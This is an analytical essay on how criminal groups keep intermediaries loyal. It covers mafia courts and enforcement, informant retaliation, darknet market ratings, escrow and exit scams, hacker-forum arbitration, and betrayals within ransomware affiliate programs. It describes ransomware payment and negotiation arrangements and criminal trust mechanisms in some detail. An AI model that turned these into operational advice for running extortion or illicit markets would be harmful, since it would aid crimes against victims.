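Gambetta illustrates the service with a Naples coachman who complained in 1863 that the horse he had just bought slipped on slopes and feared bells. A member of the Camorra used to check horse sales, taking a tip from both buyer and seller. The year before, he had helped the coachman sell a blind horse as a good one. The coachman was sure that the Camorra member would have spared him the bad purchase too, had he not been in jail.

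The blind horse example shows why a protector may not want an honest market. If buyers and sellers learned to trust each other, they would stop paying him. Gambetta suggests that a mafioso benefits from an occasional fraud against someone he doesn't protect, because it reminds everyone else why they pay for protection.

The customer must also trust the protector, who is usually more dangerous than the pilot. A mafioso who earned $5,000 from each of 50 deals a year would put $250,000 a year at risk by robbing one customer of $100,000. That should keep him honest if his other customers would hear about the robbery and could go elsewhere. But Gambetta describes mafiosi as monopolists who tolerate no competition, so dissatisfied customers may have no alternative.

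### Police, feuds and mistakes

Violence attracts the police, which can harm people other than the person who used it. Thompson (2022), in *Cosa Nostra Courts*, used declassified FBI reports from 1959 to 1977 to study how the American Cosa Nostra dealt with this problem. A member who settled a quarrel by murder got what he wanted, but the investigation could expose everyone in the organization. The organization therefore forbade members to strike each other and required the boss's permission for any murder.

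The rule sometimes failed. In 1967, Tommy Altamura, a soldier (the lowest rank of member) in New York's Gambino family, asked permission to have an associate named Tony Esperti killed. His superiors refused because there had been too many recent murders in Miami. Soon afterwards, Esperti shot Altamura dead in front of six witnesses and went to prison for life. The leadership summoned two other members to New York to explain themselves.

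A killing can also start a feud. Thompson contrasts the American organization with the 'Ndrangheta, whose custom obliged families to avenge wrongs themselves and allowed no outsider to stop them. Mafia-related murders averaged 0.43 a year per 100,000 residents in New York City between 1970 and 2003, and 2.6 in Calabria between 1983 and 2012. These rates exaggerate the difference between the organizations because New York has many more residents. With populations of about 7.5 million and 2 million, they imply roughly 32 murders a year in New York and 52 in Calabria.

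Violence also makes mistaken punishments harder to correct. Leeson and Rogers point out that a boss can refund a fine but can't bring back the dead. If every member may punish cheats and anyone who punishes wrongly, one mistake can start a war. They argue that criminals reduce this danger by giving a single boss the power to punish. He might still make as many mistakes, but his victims' friends would find it harder to retaliate. However, nobody can easily stop him from using the same power to enrich himself.

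Bosses seldom punish people in person, so they also need loyal enforcers, because a hired enforcer can testify about who gave the order. Reuter adds that a recruit may seek compensation by falsely claiming to have been injured while working for the boss, and the boss will struggle to check the claim. A recruit who really is injured can't be sure that the boss will compensate him.

### Rules and courts

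The American Cosa Nostra tried to settle quarrels before they turned violent. According to Thompson, a member first took a complaint to his captain. If the captains on each side couldn't settle it, the boss could hear the case at a "sit-down", where a captain usually spoke for each party. Captains questioned witnesses beforehand, and a hearing rarely lasted more than a few hours. One Buffalo boss ruled on a dispute over an unpaid debt within two days of hearing about it.

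Punishments ranged from censure to death, and intent mattered. A member who stole from another member might escape punishment if he could not have known whom he was robbing. Checks like these should reduce mistaken punishment, and a quick ruling gives the parties less time to take revenge.

Thompson argues that bosses had a financial reason to keep the peace, because they received a share of members' illegal income. If a police investigation costs each of 100 members $10 in income, a boss who takes a 10% share loses $100, ten times as much as any one member. A member who disliked a ruling could appeal through his boss to the Commission, a panel of nine bosses from different families that decided by majority vote. The Philadelphia boss Angelo Bruno was reluctant to let a case go that far, because he thought it would make those involved look "ridiculous".

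But a boss who wanted peace might not rule fairly, since the easiest way to keep it might be to rule for whichever party was more likely to start a fight. One Philadelphia member avoided approaching Bruno directly about a dispute because Bruno was a close friend of his opponent. Some of the evidence that the courts worked comes from the memoirs of Joseph Bonanno, a former boss who called peacekeeping a boss's main responsibility and had reason to flatter himself.

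The 'Ndrangheta created a similar body in 1991, after a war between its clans that killed about 700 people. Giacomo Lauro, the state witness who described the exchange of human hostages with Colombian suppliers, credited the body with ending the wars in the province of Reggio Calabria. Feuds declined afterwards, but clans exhausted by the war might have fought less anyway.

These courts mainly served sworn members. Associates who worked with them sometimes got a hearing, but a courier hired for one trip usually would not.

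Reuter and Paoli report that mafias often have written norms and penalties, though the American Cosa Nostra forbade its members to write anything down. Fixed penalties can help because, if a boss kills people for minor offenses, a courier who skims $500 risks nothing more by stealing the whole load.

*The governance institutions of a drug trafficking organization* (Kostelnik and Skarbek, 2013) describes the graded punishments used by La Familia Michoacana, a Mexican drug trafficking organization. A first breach of the group's code brought a beating, a second a worse beating, and a third could bring death. The code also threatened death for anyone who left. That threat may have kept people in, but a member who wanted to leave risked as much by going quietly as by informing. Besides threatening members, the group put recruits through six to eight weeks of religious instruction, paid members,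 offered them promotion and protected their families from other criminals.

### Informants and their families

The American Cosa Nostra typically murdered members who informed, according to the FBI reports that Thompson studied. Many of these reports came from members who were secretly informing, so the threat evidently did not deter everyone, and the organization could kill only the informants it discovered.

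By custom, the American organization spared an informant's relatives, but the 'Ndrangheta could kill the informant's whole family, a practice called *vendetta trasversale*. The threat should frighten people who would risk their own lives but not their children's. The killings also give surviving relatives a reason to seek revenge or protection from the state.

Gambetta uses the case of Tommaso Buscetta to show how excessive violence can backfire. Two of Buscetta's sons disappeared in September 1982, but he began to cooperate with Italian prosecutors only in 1984, so their deaths could not have been punishment for informing. A threat works only if staying loyal keeps the threatened people safe, and Buscetta's silence had not saved his sons. His confession helped bring nearly 500 people to trial in Palermo. Gambetta adds that most people who turned to the police were widows of mafiosi killed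 by other mafiosi.

Later killings, such as that of a nephew in 1995, could not prevent Buscetta's testimony, but they could still warn other potential witnesses.

Systematic data on retaliation are scarce. *Survey of Harm to Cooperators* (Williams, Stienstra and Astrada, 2016) asked US federal judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and probation offices about harm or threats to people who had cooperated with the government. Respondents reported at least 571 instances involving defendants or witnesses over three years, most often threats of physical harm.

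That number is a count, and the rate depends on how many people cooperated. If 10,000 people cooperated in those years and each instance involved a different person, about 6% suffered harm or threats. If 30,000 cooperated, about 2% did. Officials also don't hear about every threat. Even an accurate rate would not measure the danger of informing without protection, because some cooperators had protection and the most frightened people may never have cooperated.

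### Why is violence rare?

Criminals often put up with disloyalty or find another way to deal with it. Most of the New York loan sharks Reuter studied in the 1970s wanted collateral, so they didn't need violence to collect debts. A group that tried to fix prices in sports bookmaking failed because it could not identify and coerce all the bookmakers.

Violence may be rare because the threat is so effective that hardly anyone tests it, or because pay, kinship, collateral and future business are the main things keeping intermediaries loyal. Gambetta explains that loyalty based on values, interests or kinship reduces the need for violence, but fear of violence also encourages silence. An observer may therefore be unable to tell whether people keep quiet out of loyalty or fear.

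To learn what violence achieves, researchers would need to know how many betrayals each gang discovered and what it did about them, not just how many people it killed. Suppose a strict gang and a lax gang each complete 1,000 jobs a year and kill one thief. If the strict gang suffered only one theft and the lax gang suffered 50, a thief's chance of being killed was 100% in the strict gang and 2% in the lax one.

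Cheated principals in black markets, Angelo De Carlo's numbers bank and Norwegian drug debts did not always turn to violence, so these cases of ordinary theft and debt look more like the lax gang. Fear probably matters much more when the offence is informing on a mafia. The boss of the Pittsburgh family preferred negotiation and presided over unusually few killings, but the FBI reported that he would not hesitate to authorize the killing of a member who broke a serious rule.

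Some cases fit both explanations. *The value of a bad reputation* (Reuter, 1982) studies an agreement among New York waste haulers to divide up customers. Racketeers started it through their control of a corrupt union, but they later played only a secondary part in enforcing it, and most of the profits went to the haulers. The haulers may have kept to the agreement because they still feared the racketeers or because it made them money.

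A better test would look for a change in the threat of violence that left everything else the same. If the police arrested a gang's enforcer but not the people who earned its money, couriers would face less danger for the same pay. A rise in theft or informing would then suggest that fear had been keeping them loyal. The arrest of a boss is less informative, because it also puts future wages in doubt, and some bosses can still order violence from prison. Witness protection offers another test, if it becomes available to some potential informants before others. In either case, researchers would have to find out what the couriers believed about the danger, because those who hadn't heard about the change would have no reason to behave differently.

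## What keeps online criminal markets working without violence?

Someone who buys drugs online usually knows only the seller's username. If the parcel doesn't arrive, the buyer can't sue and has nobody to threaten. Online criminal markets are therefore a good test of how far criminals can cooperate when they can't easily hurt each other. In the loyalty condition, the buyer is the principal, the seller is the intermediary, and the threat of punishment, pS, is close to zero.

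*Countering Distrust in Illicit Online Networks* (Dupont and Lusthaus, 2021) lists some weaker substitutes for violence, such as knocking a rival's website offline, publishing a cheat's real identity, or making a false emergency call that sends armed police to the cheat's home. The last two work only on people whose identity or address is known. A drug customer rarely knows the seller's identity or address, although the seller has to know where to send the parcel.

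Most trade in these markets seems to go well even without violence. In *Signalling strategies and opportunistic behaviour*, Andrei and Veltri (2025) found that sellers' ratings averaged 97.7% positive across about 1.15 million reviews from AlphaBay, a large illegal marketplace that police closed in July 2017. Lusthaus (2025), whose fieldwork in 20 countries included almost 250 interviews with police, security professionals and former cybercriminals, treats cybercrime as an industry whose members have to govern themselves.

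### The value of an established name

Without violence or a hostage, the loyalty condition shrinks to

δ(w − u)/(1 − δ) ≥ G

Here w is what a seller earns under an established name, and u is what the same person would earn under a new one. If customers treated new and established names alike, u would equal w, the left side would be zero, and a seller would have no financial reason to send anything. Ratings therefore deter cheating only if newcomers earn less than established sellers.

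Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, used the sudden closure of the Evolution market in March 2015 to estimate how much worse. Evolution and another market, Agora, together had more than 90% of the online drug trade at the time. When Evolution closed, many of its sellers moved to Agora and had to start again without ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert tracked them through their public encryption keys, which identify a seller across sites and which customers use to send addresses privately.

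The sellers' prices fell by up to 9% on average, with the largest drop after seven to nine weeks. Prices recovered after 12 or 13 weeks, about how long a new seller takes to earn a high rating. The average seller lost $4,800 in revenue. Eschenbaum and Liebert also calculated that a seller whom customers can recognize as reliable takes in $1,650 a week more than one they can't tell apart from other newcomers.

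If a new name costs $4,800, a seller holding $3,000 in prepaid orders does better by sending the drugs, but one holding $10,000 does better by keeping the money and starting again. The true cost to a cheat could be higher, because honest sellers from Evolution could use their old keys to prove their identity to former customers, while a cheat has to abandon the key along with the name. It could also be lower, because the $4,800 is lost revenue and the lost profit may be smaller, and a seller who is about to retire loses nothing by cheating.

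Other studies disagree about whether a good reputation raises prices. *Order without Law* (Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, 2017) found that drug sellers with better rating histories charged more and sold faster than those with bad histories or none. But *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) found that reputation had no average effect on price in 10,465 sales on the market Silk Road 3.1. It also cites a review of research on legal and illegal online markets, in which about 41% of studies found that a good reputation had no effect on price or lowered it.

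The type of product may be part of the explanation. Holtkamp and colleagues found that, for drugs other than prescription medicines, prices were about 0.7% higher for each additional percentage point in the share of five-star reviews. They found no such premium for prescription medicines. Buyers can check the markings on a factory-made pill against a reference picture, but they can't check a powder this way, so the seller's record matters more for powders.

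How researchers measure reputation also affects what they find. About nine in ten buyers on Silk Road 3.1 gave the top rating, so the scores did little to separate good sellers from bad ones. A good reputation may also bring in more customers at the same price, which a study of prices would miss. I put more weight on the Evolution result because that study compared the same sellers before and after they lost their ratings for a reason unrelated to their conduct.

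Keeping the same name also makes a criminal easier for the police to track. Pacific Standard's *Call Me i$Hm@eL* describes a British identity thief who changed his nickname up to 20 times but always kept part of it recognizable to the right people. A hacker in Southeast Asia had used the same name since his teens because people trusted it. Anyone who changes names has to tell trusted partners discreetly or build a new reputation.

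### Vouching, rank and deposits

A new seller with no record can trade on the reputation of an established member who vouches for them. If the seller then cheats, the member's own reputation suffers, so the member has a reason to choose carefully and perhaps to put pressure on the seller later. This works only if other people remember who vouched for whom.

A deposit works more directly because it is a hostage in the sense of H. If a market takes $1,000 from every new seller and keeps it when the seller cheats, each new name costs a cheater $1,000 more. But sellers then have to trust the market with their money.

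Holt, Smirnova and Hutchings (2016), in *Examining signals of trust in criminal markets online*, studied what buyers responded to on six forums that traded stolen payment card data between 2007 and 2012. Buyers typically paid first and waited a day or two for the data. The researchers compared the number of positive comments on each advertisement with features of the advertisement and the seller. About 78% of advertisements received no feedback.

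| Feature | Positive comments, compared with similar advertisements without it |
|---|---|
| Seller has a regular member's rank | about 21 times as many |
| Russian-language advertisement | about 18 times as many |
| Customer support offered | 2.4 times as many |
| Western Union payment accepted | 93% fewer |
| Escrow offered | no clear difference |

Rank takes time to earn, and fluent Russian slang is hard to fake. But a seller can easily advertise escrow and then refuse it when a buyer asks, so the offer is a poor signal by Gambetta's standard. The two largest ratios are imprecise, and only about 2% of the advertisements were in Russian. Positive comments are also an imperfect measure of honesty, since cheats can write their own. Sellers with more negative comments also had more positive ones, perhaps because busy sellers collect both, or because cheats posted praise to hide complaints.

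### How escrow changes the temptation

With escrow, the market holds the customer's payment until the customer confirms that the goods have arrived, then pays the seller. If the customer says nothing, the market pays the seller automatically after a few weeks. If the customer and seller disagree, the market's staff may settle the dispute.

Suppose a $200 order costs the seller $100 to supply. Without escrow, the seller makes $100 by sending it and $200 by not sending it. With escrow, a seller who sends nothing gets the $200 only if the customer fails to complain or the staff reject the complaint. Cheating therefore earns no more than honest trade, on average, once the customer has at least a 50% chance of a refund. In the loyalty condition, escrow reduces G, so even a seller who plans to retire next week has less reason to cheat.

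But customers can lie as well. If staff can't tell what happened and refund half of all complaints, a customer who falsely denies receiving the drugs has an even chance of getting them free. Raising the refund rate deters more dishonest sellers but also tempts more dishonest customers. The staff can check each side's past disputes, but someone with a new username has none. The same problem arises when a courier reports a seizure, although in that case a customs officer can supply a document.

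The measured benefit of escrow is modest. Andrei and Veltri searched AlphaBay's reviews for words such as "scammer" and found about 21% less apparent fraud in sales that used escrow. Sellers with better ratings and longer records also had fewer such reviews, but these reviews were more common when descriptions had a more positive tone and a more varied vocabulary. Sellers chose whether to offer escrow, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who demanded early payment. Some customers may also have written "scammer" about a parcel lost in the post.

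Escrow doesn't necessarily reassure buyers either. Contexts' *are you holding?* summarizes earlier research by Andrei and others in which escrow appeared to lower trust in online drug deals. Buyers may take it as a sign that the seller has not yet earned their trust, or may worry about who holds the money.

### Arbitration on Darkode

Darkode was an invitation-only forum for hackers who traded malicious software and stolen data. In 2013 another hacker published thousands of screenshots of its discussions. Dupont and Lusthaus analyzed all 160 disputes in the section where members accused each other of cheating.

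Vetting had not kept cheats out, and one member wrote that "everyone can scam everyone". Seventy-five members faced at least one accusation, equal to about 22% of the forum's 348 profiles. Nearly 58% of the complaints were against sellers and only 7.5% against buyers, as one would expect where buyers often pay first. One person drew six complaints under five names, though members often recognised returning cheats.

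Anyone could comment or post evidence, usually records of private chats. The accused replied in 38% of cases. Arguments often turned into insults, and an administrator closed one by telling everyone involved on both sides to grow up.

Only 23% of the disputes reached a clear outcome. The forum banned the accused in 12.5% of cases, ordered some repayment in 9.4% and suspended the accused in 1.2%. The median loss was $300 among the 74 disputes that gave a figure. Suppose a seller who steals $300 has a 9% chance of having to repay it and a 14% chance of exclusion. The theft is profitable on average unless membership is worth more than about $2,000 to the seller. Membership may have been worth that much to an established dealer but not to a guest on temporary access, and guests and people of unknown status received more than 83% of the accusations. Junior members may also have been afraid to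 accuse senior ones.

These figures could understate how well Darkode's arbitration worked. Members could also complain to the administrators privately, and a public accusation may have lost a seller business even when nobody ruled on it. The forum also did not have to prevent every theft, because a hacker who expects to lose $300 now and then can treat the loss as a business expense.

### When the escrow holder runs off

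Escrow protects the customer from the seller, but whoever holds the money can steal it. In 2015, Evolution's administrators closed the market and kept the money they held for its users, which is called an exit scam. They blocked withdrawals, blamed technical problems, and took the site offline within a week. According to Eschenbaum and Liebert, they left with about 130,000 bitcoins, then worth $34 million. Traders took two or three days to realize what was happening, partly because Evolution was known for its stability and professionalism.

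The loyalty condition suggests why this temptation is so hard to remove. Suppose a market sells $1 million of goods a week, takes a 4% commission and holds each payment for two weeks. It earns $40,000 a week and has $2 million in escrow, which equals 50 weeks of commission. The ratio is the same in a market ten times as large, because commission and escrow grow together. An operator who expects fewer than 50 more weeks of business gains more by stealing the escrow than by staying. Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter (2020), in *Reputation transferability across contexts*, note that these markets rarely last longer than a year.

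Money that traders leave in their accounts makes the theft even more attractive. Holding payments for less time would reduce the temptation but also give customers less time to complain. Some markets have instead required two of three parties (the customer, the seller and the market) to approve each payment. The operator then can't take the money alone, but could still side with a dishonest seller in a dispute in return for a share.

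### Murders that nobody carries out

Websites that offer contract killings show what happens when none of these tools works. Besa Mafia, the best known, took customers' bitcoins in the mid-2010s but carried out no killings. Stephen Allwine, a Minnesota man, paid it thousands of dollars in 2016 to have his wife murdered. When no killer came, he murdered her himself later that year.

A customer of such a site can't inspect a sample or start with a small order. The operator can invent past successes and write the reviews, and if the site offers escrow, the operator probably controls that too. A cheated customer can't complain without confessing to a serious crime, and few customers would order a second time anyway. Every term on the left side of the loyalty condition is therefore close to zero, while G is the whole fee. A real killer would also have to compete with fraudsters, who can charge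 less for the same service because they never have to provide it.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

In 2016 Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi examined whether criminals could use smart contracts instead of an escrow holder. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single person controls. It can hold a payment and release it automatically when a condition is met. If the contract is well written, neither party can take the money early, and there is no operator who could steal it.

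The difficulty is in checking the condition. A program can test by computation whether a file or a password is the right one, but it needs an outside report to confirm that a suitcase reached Bogotá. Whoever controls that report can sell a false one, much as a dishonest escrow holder can side with the wrong party.

### Which jobs suit these tools?

These tools work best when the product is digital, the buyer can check it quickly, and the two sides can divide the deal into small parts. If a programmer delivers $10,000 of work in 20 pieces, neither side has to risk much more than $500. Schelling advised dividing deals into small steps like this, and doing so doesn't require either side to know the other's name.

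They do much less for a principal who has to hand over something valuable. Escrow could hold back a Dutch cash courier's €6,000 fee until the money arrived, but a courier who stole the €303,000 load would hardly miss the fee. Escrow would work only if the courier deposited nearly as much as the load was worth, and anyone with that much money probably wouldn't take the job. The same reasoning applies to bank accounts. One Darkode member warned that people who hand them out to strangers should expect to be cheated 90% of the time, though that figure was an impression and not a measurement.

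These markets are also poorly suited to long jobs. A front person may hold shares faithfully for 20 years and then refuse to give them up, and no market described here has lasted long enough to hold a deposit until then.

Ratings and escrow also don't protect against informing, because they reward delivery, and an undercover officer or an informant can deliver on time. The distributors of ANOM, the messaging network that the FBI secretly ran, supplied working phones, so a satisfied customer would have had good reason to leave a positive review.

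## Why do ransomware gangs and their affiliates betray each other?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminals behind it often know each other only by nickname, and many meet on forums that arbitrate disputes. But they can steal far more from each other at once than online drug dealers can, because a single ransom can run to tens of millions of dollars.

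Many gangs split the work through an affiliate program, also known as "ransomware as a service" (RaaS). Thomas, in *The Evolution of Qilin RaaS*, describes Qilin, a Russian-speaking program active since 2022. Its operators supply the software, a website for publishing stolen data and a place to negotiate with victims. The affiliates break into a company's network, copy its data and lock its files. They demand money to unlock the files and keep the data private, and receive most of the ransom.

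Either side can look like the principal. Operators recruit affiliates and set the rules, but affiliates choose the victims and can take their skills elsewhere. Group-IB, a security company, regards most programs as resources that criminals use to pressure victims, which would make the affiliates the principals.

### What each side can steal

The opportunities for theft depend on who controls four things.

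| Asset | What its holder can do to a partner |
|---|---|
| Wallet that receives the ransom | Keep the partner's share |
| Negotiation with the victim | Settle secretly and say the victim refused to pay |
| Stolen data | Take it to another program and demand a second ransom |
| Keys that unlock the files | Sell them to the victim behind the partner's back |

There is less to steal when the affiliate, rather than the operator, holds the wallet that receives the ransom. If a victim pays $1 million and the affiliate is owed 80%, an operator holding the wallet can steal $800,000, but an affiliate holding it can steal only $200,000.

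Some programs let ransoms go to the affiliate's wallet first. Thomas reports that Qilin's representative, "Haise", said in 2023 that Qilin did this. Qilin's affiliates could then keep up to 80% of ransoms of $3 million or less, and up to 85% of larger ones. Cyber Daily's *Hacker infighting exposes Qilin ransomware affiliate panel* reports that a forum user called "Nova" later claimed that Qilin used its own wallets. Nova probably spoke for a rival program, so may have made the accusation to lure away Qilin's affiliates.

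An operator who lets affiliates hold the wallet can still find out who has paid by keeping control of the decryption keys. A victim who pays to unlock files expects a working key, and if only the operator has it, the affiliate can't supply it without revealing the payment. This check fails when the victim pays only to keep stolen data secret, because the affiliate can promise silence without the operator's help.

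### Operators who kept the money

The best-known theft by an operator followed the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States. *Gang Wars*, the security company Trellix's account of feuds between gangs, reports that "notchy", an affiliate of the ALPHV program (also called BlackCat), complained on a forum that March. Notchy said that the victim had paid $22 million, but that ALPHV had suspended the affiliate's accounts and paid nothing. ALPHV's operator asked notchy to wait, then closed the program and kept the money. A fake notice on ALPHV's website blamed the FBI for the closure.

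If ALPHV had promised notchy 80%, it was entitled to a commission of $4.4 million and gained another $17.6 million by stealing notchy's share. With δ = 0.9, an operator's future business is worth nine months of commission, so ALPHV would have needed to expect almost $2 million a month in commission for honesty to be as profitable as theft. The FBI had also seized several of its websites in December 2023, which may have made ALPHV expect less time in business. If δ had fallen to 0.7, it would have needed about $7.5 million a month. These figures depend on the assumed split, and one forum user put the affiliate's loss at only $10 million.

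Notchy had lost the money but still held 4 terabytes of data belonging to the victim and its partners. The operator of a new program called RansomHub advised notchy to keep the data. The victim had already paid $22 million, but it faced extortion again in April 2024, when it appeared on RansomHub's leak site with a description identical to notchy's forum post. Trellix infers that notchy had probably joined RansomHub.

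Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) makes a similar point about another gang. If victims conclude that payment doesn't buy silence, they will pay less for it, so one affiliate's revenge can reduce everyone else's income.

LockBit, another large program, faced a smaller claim. In January 2024, two Russian-language forums banned accounts linked to LockBit for failing to pay $4 million to "michon", who had provided access to a victim's network. The bans mattered less because a third forum, RAMP, let LockBit stay, so it could still recruit there.

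Affiliates have few other ways to punish an operator. Krebs (2026) explains in *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’* that Russian authorities generally ignore or co-opt hackers who leave Russian businesses and citizens alone. An affiliate can give an operator's name to foreign police, but the threat is weak while the operator stays in Russia and on good terms with officials there.

### Affiliates who cheated their operators

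Affiliates can also give away a program's secrets. In August 2021, an affiliate of Conti, then one of the largest gangs, published the operators' training manuals after complaining about pay. The manuals were useful to anyone who wanted to do the same work. SOCRadar's *Inside The Gentlemen Ransomware Leak* (2026) reports that members of a later gang, The Gentlemen, referred to a Conti guide, possibly one from the 2021 leak, as training material.

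In October 2026, the security company CloudSEK exposed an affiliate of The Gentlemen who called himself "Azazel". He ran his own leak site, Leakned, and collected money from victims without giving the gang its share, according to *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026). *Ransomware affiliate robbed victims and his own gang too* (IntelFusions, 2026) adds that he used The Gentlemen's tools, negotiation channels and ransom note against more than two dozen organizations. None of these victims appeared on the gang's own leak site.

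Azazel's motive is not obvious, because The Gentlemen take only 10%. He saved $100,000 for every $1 million he collected, but gave up the publicity of a well-known leak site. He may have cared more about keeping control of the data. *No honor amongst thieves, as hacker betrays his own gang* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a 22-terabyte archive that Azazel built to last through several campaigns. An affiliate with such an archive could return to old victims without asking an operator.

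CloudSEK found Azazel because one of his servers displayed its files to any visitor. The servers are good evidence of what he took from his victims but weaker evidence of what the victims paid him, so The Gentlemen may have lost little.

An affiliate can run a separate brand without betraying its program if the program allows it. Trellix reports that in March 2025 a program called DragonForce began letting affiliates operate under their own names while using its services. Affiliates who wanted independence could then have some of what Azazel wanted without hiding it.

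### Deposits and declarations of loyalty

In April 2025, a year after RansomHub welcomed notchy, its operator, "koley", said that insiders had betrayed the program and complained that notchy had left just before an attack on it. Koley asked the remaining affiliates to prove their loyalty by sending one bitcoin each, then worth more than $80,000. The payment was in effect a bond, but the program looked close to collapse, and an affiliate who paid would have been trusting koley not to copy ALPHV. Koley also threatened to reveal the real identities of some of the alleged traitors and admitted contacting the authorities about them. RansomHub's last known victims date from the same month.

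Other programs require less. In June 2025, DragonForce began requiring new affiliates to have a referral from an existing member or pay a $10,000 deposit. The Gentlemen ask recruits to show files or data from an intended target before giving them the software, according to StealthMole's *From RAMP to Ransom* (2025). Recruits who can't must explain why and pay $1,500, which the gang promises to refund after the first ransom.

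The $1,500 would do little to deter theft. The gang returns it after the first successful payment, which is also when the affiliate first has any ransom money to steal. It works better as a filter against people who never intended to attack anyone. Stolen files are probably a stronger filter, because an undercover officer could easily find $1,500 but would have trouble justifying a real break-in. (An officer with files from a cooperative company might still pass.)

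### The rise of The Gentlemen

The Gentlemen grew out of a quarrel between an affiliate and an operator. Group-IB identifies its leader as "hastalamuerte", a Russian speaker who had worked with Qilin. On July 22, 2025, hastalamuerte complained on RAMP that Qilin had cost him $48,000.

By his account, he had attacked 14 targets for Qilin in six weeks and demanded $500,000 from one of them. A firm acting for that victim offered Qilin's support staff $60,000, and he and the staff decided they would settle for $200,000. The chat with the firm disappeared before they reached a deal. He asked for $48,000, 80% of the $60,000 offer, and wondered whether Qilin was holding other negotiations without telling its affiliates.

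Even if every detail is true, this doesn't prove that Qilin stole anything. The firm may have walked away, and nobody showed that the victim had paid. But an affiliate who can't see the negotiation can't tell whether the deal failed or was made in secret, so Qilin couldn't easily prove its innocence.

Group-IB concludes that Hastalamuerte had probably planned to leave Qilin anyway and used the dispute to damage its reputation before launching a competitor. When someone asked why he had waited 20 days, he replied that he had been busy writing his own ransomware, so that chats wouldn't get lost in future. A sample of The Gentlemen's software had already appeared online five days before the complaint. The timing supports Group-IB's conclusion, but Hastalamuerte might also have had a genuine grievance and prepared to leave because he already distrusted Qilin.

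His new program offered affiliates 90% of each ransom, compared with the 80% that Krebs gives as the industry standard. On a $1 million ransom, the affiliate's income rises by 12.5%, from $800,000 to $900,000, while the operator's falls by half. The operator needs twice as much ransom money to earn the same commission, so the offer makes sense only if it attracts many affiliates or unusually good ones.

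The Gentlemen's offer also dealt with hastalamuerte's complaint about Qilin. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), based on the gang's internal chats, found that the affiliate owned the wallet and ran the negotiation. The administrator sent victims who contacted him back to the affiliate. A 90% share would be a riskier promise if the operator received the money, because he could then steal the affiliate's $900,000 from every $1 million. When the affiliate holds the wallet, he can withhold at most $100,000 from the operator.

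This arrangement moves much of the problem into the affiliate's own team. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) found that several affiliates often worked on one attack and split the 90%. If three people were to share $900,000 equally, whoever held the wallet could steal $600,000 from the other two, six times what the operator stood to lose.

### A leak that may not have been a betrayal

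In early May 2026, someone obtained The Gentlemen's internal chats and offered to sell them for $10,000. The administrator had already acknowledged a breach on May 4. Unit 42's *Hospitality Hacks and Retail Reality Checks* (2026) attributes the leak to an "alleged insider", which would make it another case of defection.

Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) traces the leak instead to an attack on 4VPS, a company that hosted part of the gang's computer systems. 4VPS had disclosed a breach on May 2, and the gang's administrator also blamed the company. He had a motive, because a careless hosting company would alarm affiliates less than a traitor. But the company's disclosure came first, so the outside attack seems the better explanation.

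The administrator did worry about insiders, and had written in February that if "rats" were on board again, the gang would remove them and change its web address while keeping its database. SOCRadar found that the gang also limited what an informer could take. Affiliates could generate copies of the ransomware, but not all of them received its source code, and members exchanged sensitive passwords outside the main chat system. These precautions reduce G in the loyalty condition because they leave an affiliate with less to sell.

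The leak was also incomplete. Ransom-ISAC counted 3,366 messages covering about six months, and found 66 victims in them, or about 16% of the number then publicly linked to the gang. Researchers disagree about hastalamuerte's position. Check Point Research thinks that he and the administrator, "zeta88", are very likely the same person, while KELA read the chats as showing that he was a separate person who supplied access to victims' networks.

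The administrator responded with a Russian proverb about dogs barking while the caravan moves on, then listed planned upgrades. His confidence was justified, as Infosecurity Magazine's *The Gentlemen Overtakes Qilin as Most Prolific Ransomware Threat* reports 300 attacks by The Gentlemen from March to May 2026 and 289 by Qilin.

That quarter included only a few weeks after the leak, so later figures are a better test. In August, Qilin named 159 victims and The Gentlemen named 94, according to *Qilin retakes the ransomware top spot from The Gentlemen* (IntelFusions, 2026). The Gentlemen's total may not show a decline, because they publish names in large batches and a monthly total depends on when the batches appear. In October, *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) still described the two gangs as dominating a market with almost 3,000 attacks in three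 months. The Gentlemen also remained active after CloudSEK exposed Azazel. In November they threatened the chipmaker Nvidia, though *Nvidia ransom demand* (Naprys, 2026) reported that they had provided no proof of a breach.

### The negotiator who worked for both sides

Victims also depend on people they can't fully watch. Many hire a professional negotiator, who learns how much the victim can afford and what its insurance covers. The attackers would pay well for that information.

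Angelo Martino was a negotiator at DigitalMint, a US company that helped ransomware victims. Starting in April 2023, BlackCat attackers paid him for confidential information about five of the company's clients. The US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* announced in July 2026 that he would serve 70 months in prison. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* puts the five clients' ransoms at $75.3 million in total, including nearly $26.8 million from a nonprofit.

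In a chat that one client could read, Martino pleaded that the company was losing money and offered $1 million. In a private chat, he told the attacker to keep refusing and promised to find out the most the client would pay. The attacker refused, and the client eventually paid nearly $16.5 million. Reading every message in the official chat would not have revealed the betrayal, because the two men were staging the negotiation for the client.

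If the attackers had promised Martino 10% of each ransom, pushing a client's payment from $6.5 million to $16.5 million would have earned him an extra $1 million, probably several years' salary. Prosecutors said he did receive a portion of the ransoms, and the authorities seized about $10 million in assets from him. Some of that may have come from separate attacks he took part in with two other security professionals.

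DigitalMint had the legal safeguards that criminal principals lack. It also ran background checks, but according to court records, Martino was already committing crimes when the company hired him in 2022. DigitalMint said he had hidden his conduct and that it dismissed him as soon as the Justice Department told it about the investigation in April 2025. That was about a year and a half after the last of the five clients had paid. Legal remedies eventually punished him, but they did not help his clients notice the fraud during negotiations.

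### Why the trade survives

Betrayal destroys some programs, but their affiliates still find work. Thomas reports that a group called FIN12 had worked with the program that became Qilin and with five others, including Conti and ALPHV. Silent Push's *No Place to Hide* describes another affiliate that worked with LockBit, Black Basta and Qilin before moving to The Gentlemen. Trellix found that some affiliates keep accounts with several competing programs so they can move a victim to another program if one fails.

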